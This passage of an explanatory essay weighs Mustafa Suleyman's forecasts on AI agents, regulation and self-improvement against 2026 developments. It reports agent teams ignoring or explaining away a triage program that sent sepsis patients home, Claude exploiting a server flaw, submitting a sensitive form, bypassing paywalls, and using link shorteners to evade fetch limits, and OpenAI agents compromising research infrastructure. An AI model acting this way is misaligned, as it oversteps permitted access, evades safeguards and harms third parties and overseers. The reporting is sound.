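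Microsoft announced its attempt at such an agent, Copilot Actions, in April 2025 with partners including Booking.com and OpenTable. Suleyman told Husain that it could buy the wrong thing, but that it was "quite safe" because it always asked permission before its next action. Asking permission makes the agent safer but less autonomous, and a shopper who has to approve every step of ordering ten presents may find it quicker to order them alone. Suleyman expected the technology to work within six to twelve months or, at worst, 18 months, which would be June 2027.

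By late 2026 Microsoft's newest agents were for office work. TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026) reported that in November, at its Ignite conference, the company presented Copilot Workspaces, where several people can share and edit a long-running job that agents carry out. Another feature, Today, reminds workers of tasks and emails without being asked, but it had only just entered private preview. Autopilot, which goes further, was available only to selected customers. None of these is the consumer shopping agent that Suleyman described to Husain. Office work may be easier to start with because an employer can decide which files and systems an agent may use, but TechSpot noted that some companies had not had the return they expected from agents.

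### Conversation as the interface

Suleyman was right that people would give computers instructions in ordinary language, but less accurate about speech. The day after Microsoft added a voice to Copilot in October 2024, he said in the Madrona talk that a demonstration might work 70% of the time, but wide adoption required 99%, including pausing at the right moments and handling interruptions. The agents that took on the most demanding work in the next two years, such as Claude Code, mainly took typed instructions. Typing suits that work because programmers need to give exact file names and paste in error messages, and they can read a list of changes faster than they can listen to one.

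Agents also need less conversation as they improve. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may exchange ten messages in five minutes, while someone who gives an agent a day's work may write one paragraph and come back in the evening. With a feature like Today, the software may start the exchange itself. Clicking hasn't disappeared, but Copilot Actions made Suleyman's prediction come true in an odd way by clicking on the user's behalf.

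### AIs that deal with other AIs

Suleyman's prediction that AIs would talk to other AIs has come true most clearly in teams of agents that one developer controls. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such teams behave as safely as a single agent running on the same model.

In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They received 400 synthetic patient records and were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The two goals were deliberately incompatible, so the agents had to choose which one to sacrifice. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people,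 which would raise the average cost to about $1,445.

In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs scored 59 percentage points lower on catching sepsis than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task. Developers therefore can't use tests of one agent to predict how a team will behave.

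Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. An agent that had written one part of the program was less likely to run the whole program and discover it was sending sick patients home. Agents that did discover this were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as outside their task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document first.

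The two goals conflict, so a lower safety score went with lower costs, and the teams were not simply worse at the job. On average, they spent less than single agents did to save patients. The experiment also covers only part of what Suleyman had in mind. All the agents in a team ran on the same model and shared a goal, whereas he told the Madrona audience that a person's AI would query AIs outside its own company's "ecosystem" in real time. A shopper's agent and a shop's agent would aim for different prices, and a safety lead cannot resolve that conflict.

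### Unintended actions on real websites

An agent with "the potential freedom" to act, in Suleyman's phrase, can also act where it shouldn't. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
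- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

A link shortener gives a page a second address, so a filter that checks only the address may let the page through. Much of this behaviour looks like persistence. An agent that treats an error message as an obstacle will look for another way to complete the task. Its user wants this when a courier is fully booked on Thursday, but it becomes a violation when the obstacle is a paywall or a security limit.

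Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and said that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It also called them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Outsiders have few ways to check that judgment, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But the company had little to gain by inventing such cases, and the people who built the model were observing it when they occurred.

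Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents test mistakes from affecting other people's websites, but makes it harder to learn before release how an agent will behave on live sites.

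## The regulation Suleyman expected and the rules that followed

In the interview with Heaven, Suleyman wanted limits on interactive AI and sounded confident that governments could impose them. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder has a simple solution* (2023) quoted him asking for "provable safety all the way from the actual code" to how an AI deals with people and other AIs, and to the "motivations and incentives" of the companies building it. He wanted to rule out recursive self-improvement, saying nobody would want an AI to "go off and update its own code without you having oversight". He suggested that this should "maybe" require a licence, like handling anthrax or nuclear materials.

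Suleyman was "optimistic" about effective regulation. Heaven went further in the introduction that OODA Loop reprinted, writing that Suleyman didn't think robust regulation would be hard to achieve.

### What provable safety would require

To prove that an AI is safe, someone has to define exactly what it must never do, describe the system and its surroundings mathematically, and show that no possible input leads to a forbidden result. Researchers have completed proofs like this for some ordinary software. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification.

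The shop that sold the broken kettle could use the same method for part of its agent. A programmer could prove that the refund tool never pays more than £50 on an order, whatever the model outputs, because ordinary code outside the model checks the amount. This is the kind of boundary Suleyman wanted, but it covers only one tool. The agent could still email the customer a promise of £500, and the programmer would need a mathematical definition of a promise to prove that it never will.

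Proofs about the model itself are much harder. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, so there are no written rules to check. Researchers can prove narrow facts about small neural networks, for example that slightly changing the pixels of a particular picture won't change its label, but nobody can prove that a leading language model will never deceive a customer.

Testing cannot fill the gap because there are too many possible messages to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^5,000 possible messages of 1,000 fragments. Three million independent trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a million, but only if the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same way when tested. No proof can cover companies' incentives, and the nearest substitute is an outside audit.

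### Containment and the case for optimism

*The Coming Wave* is much gloomier than the interview. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023), an extract from the book, defines containment as a set of technical, social and legal mechanisms for controlling technology. Suleyman wrote that containment "is not, on the face of it, possible" and yet "must be possible". He argued that regulation was essential but not enough, because it would not stop accidents or determined criminals, and because countries want to lead in the same technologies they want to restrain.

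He also listed questions for judging how hard a technology is to contain. Agents look hard to contain on most of them, since they are general-purpose, made of software, able to act without supervision and valuable to rival states. Physical constraints make containment easier, because training the best models takes scarce chips and skills. Suleyman used this point in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* to argue that people could keep control, because AI runs on chips and fibre-optic cables. Only 19% of the 213 AI experts surveyed for Axios were confident that humans would stay in control.

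The book and the interview are partly compatible. Someone can expect governments to pass sensible laws and still doubt that the laws will be enough. But the obstacles in the book also make the laws harder to pass, since a government that fears falling behind a rival has a reason not to restrict its own companies.

Suleyman's experience at Google also supported the gloomier view. He told 80,000 Hours that it took two years to set up an outside ethics board, whose nine members had no legal power to block anything. A campaign against one member's views on gay and transgender people broke up the board within about a week.

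Suleyman's model for regulation was aviation, where he credited "an extremely strict licensing regime" with making aircraft "unbelievably safe". Aviation regulators must approve a design before it carries passengers, and they know what to test. A wing, for example, must bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. AI agents have no agreed equivalent. The comparison with anthrax has a different weakness. A laboratory either holds anthrax or does not, but AI's contribution to its own development can range from correcting a typo in the training code to designing the next model, so a licensing law would have to draw a line somewhere in between.

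Suleyman told Axios that he would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation" than regulate too late. He saw no real harm yet, and said companies would be "welcoming government in" when their models were 100 times larger. He expected Inflection to reach that size within 18 months, by about March 2025, but by then the US government was removing AI rules.

### The laws now in force

Wiblin asked Suleyman which of the AI companies' voluntary commitments should become law. He named audits of model size and a framework for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioweapons, and added a ban on using models for electioneering. He did not include self-improvement, although he suggested licensing it in his interview with Heaven that month.

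In July 2023 seven companies, including Inflection and Microsoft, made commitments to the White House on security testing and related matters. Microsoft (2023) also promised to keep its high-risk models "within human control". In October 2023 President Joe Biden went further with an executive order that required developers to report on their largest training runs and share safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though such an order cannot repeal those laws.

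California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but they do not need permission to proceed. The plans must cover models used inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, so the act comes closer than any other binding American rule to addressing self-improvement. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027.

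The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The Act's preamble lists models "training other models" among the risks to consider. Under a delay the Commission proposed in November 2025, the rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants start by December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products start by August 2028.

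The delay matters for agents in those uses but has little bearing on self-improvement. A bigger gap is that the Act generally applies to models on the EU market, so it may not cover a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research. China's 2023 rules have a similar gap. They require security assessments for some generative AI services before the public can use them, but exempt research that is not offered to the public.

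As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to license recursive self-improvement.

### Bills and promises in the United States

The proposals before Congress come closer to what Suleyman had in mind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious bills, each of which would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most resembles aviation licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues noted that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

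Requiring a licence to release a model would still leave much of the danger Suleyman described unaddressed. A laboratory could use one unreleased model to build a second, and the second to build a third, then apply for a licence only for the one it wanted to sell. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, is the least prescriptive.

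None of the three is law, and their prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

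Trump had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", but on 29 September he signed a voluntary safety accord with leading AI executives. A White House body called the SI Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These measures may change what companies do, but a president can drop them as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order.

### How much AI development is automated

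While Congress debated, AI took over much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said that figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

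Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents research an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

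OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Suleyman's phrase, an AI updating "its own code without you having oversight", only partly describes current practice. AI writes much of the code used to build its successors. The closest match to "without you having oversight" comes from an Anthropic investor video that Willison (2026) transcribed. In it, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said a Claude model had got Claude running on AMD chips in three days "with basically no human intervention". The model was rewriting software that Claude runs on, but the company had assigned it the task. No laboratory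 has reported an AI that designs and trains its own successor without people.

But human oversight is weakening. Anthropic found that human code review had become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now also checks proposed changes. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service used for training and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.

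A later restriction at OpenAI shows why it would be hard to license this work model by model. A licence attached to one model might mostly push research onto the next-best one. In August the company required researchers to run its Astra model in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models.

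OpenAI hopes automated research will help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear alignment will not keep pace. OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and it thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards full self-improvement.

### Suleyman's changing view of the danger

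In September 2023, Suleyman estimated that AI might become dangerous in itself in about a decade. He meant this loosely, telling Wiblin that he could predict only in blocks of time and that ten years meant the medium term. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that he saw no sign of AIs improving themselves or operating autonomously, and expected those abilities to start emerging in five years, "maybe 10 years". He had described them to Wiblin as warning signs that could bring the danger closer. His 2025 estimate put these warning signs between 2030 and 2035, which was, if anything, later than his earlier forecast implied, since that had put the danger itself around 2033.

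Within five months, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. In November, *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reported Suleyman's alarm about AI improving AI, which he called a dangerous capability. This is a marked change of tone in under a year, though not necessarily a new date for catastrophe.

Microsoft's answer under Suleyman is "humanist superintelligence", which Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes as very capable systems that serve people, tend to specialise in particular fields and work "within limits". According to *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*, a summary of Suleyman's interview with Semafor, such a system cannot have total autonomy, improve itself or set its own goals.

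Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might "run away from us" until it could prove the system would remain safe. Taken literally, this is close to a ban, because nobody can prove this. In practice, Microsoft decides which systems might run away and what counts as proof. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) treats the ability to do expert-level AI research autonomously as a risk to assess in the company's most advanced models, which is a weaker commitment than ruling out self-improvement.

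In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027. Suleyman saw it as a constitution of sorts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft sets out a chain of command and a list of constraints, but it is company policy, which Microsoft can rewrite.

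### Rules shaped by the companies they bind

Companies that race to build powerful AI can gain from the rules they help to write. A licence that costs millions to obtain is a small expense for Microsoft but may put a start-up out of business. Microsoft supported a coordinated global licensing regime for the most advanced models as early as 2023, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*. A company can sincerely support a rule that also hurts its rivals, but its stake in the outcome is a reason to have someone else write the details.

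Anthropic ran into this objection in June 2026, when it announced hidden safeguards that would make Claude less useful to people developing advanced language models. It gave as part of its reasoning that recent models could speed up their own development, but Anthropic itself could still use Claude for that work. Willison noted that the company retreated after an outcry from researchers. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that a company sincerely trying to slow self-improvement would bar itself from using its top model for such research and let everyone else use it. Howard did not want a slowdown; his point was that the policy served Anthropic's interests.

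In 2023, Suleyman wanted limits on publishing the most powerful future models for anyone to download. He admitted that this was "a bit of a total conflict of interest" for someone who had raised so much money, but still thought he was right. He told 80,000 Hours that people who work on safety have to build the systems, because otherwise they will always be a couple of years behind. He added that others would build them even if Inflection didn't, and that taking part gave the company a say in agreements such as the White House commitments.

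The first part of that reply is somewhat persuasive, since researchers cannot study a model's newest failures without access to it. But they don't need to own the company to get access. Suleyman suggested to Wiblin that professional security testers could examine models, because they have a commercial reason to keep secrets and could still say publicly whether a company met a standard. The argument that others will build the systems anyway is weaker, because every competitor can use it to justify going ahead.

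Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief* that by September 2026 Suleyman was asking laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties". He warned that the laboratories would first have to find a neutral third party and decide what it would do. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join any safety pact between the laboratories.
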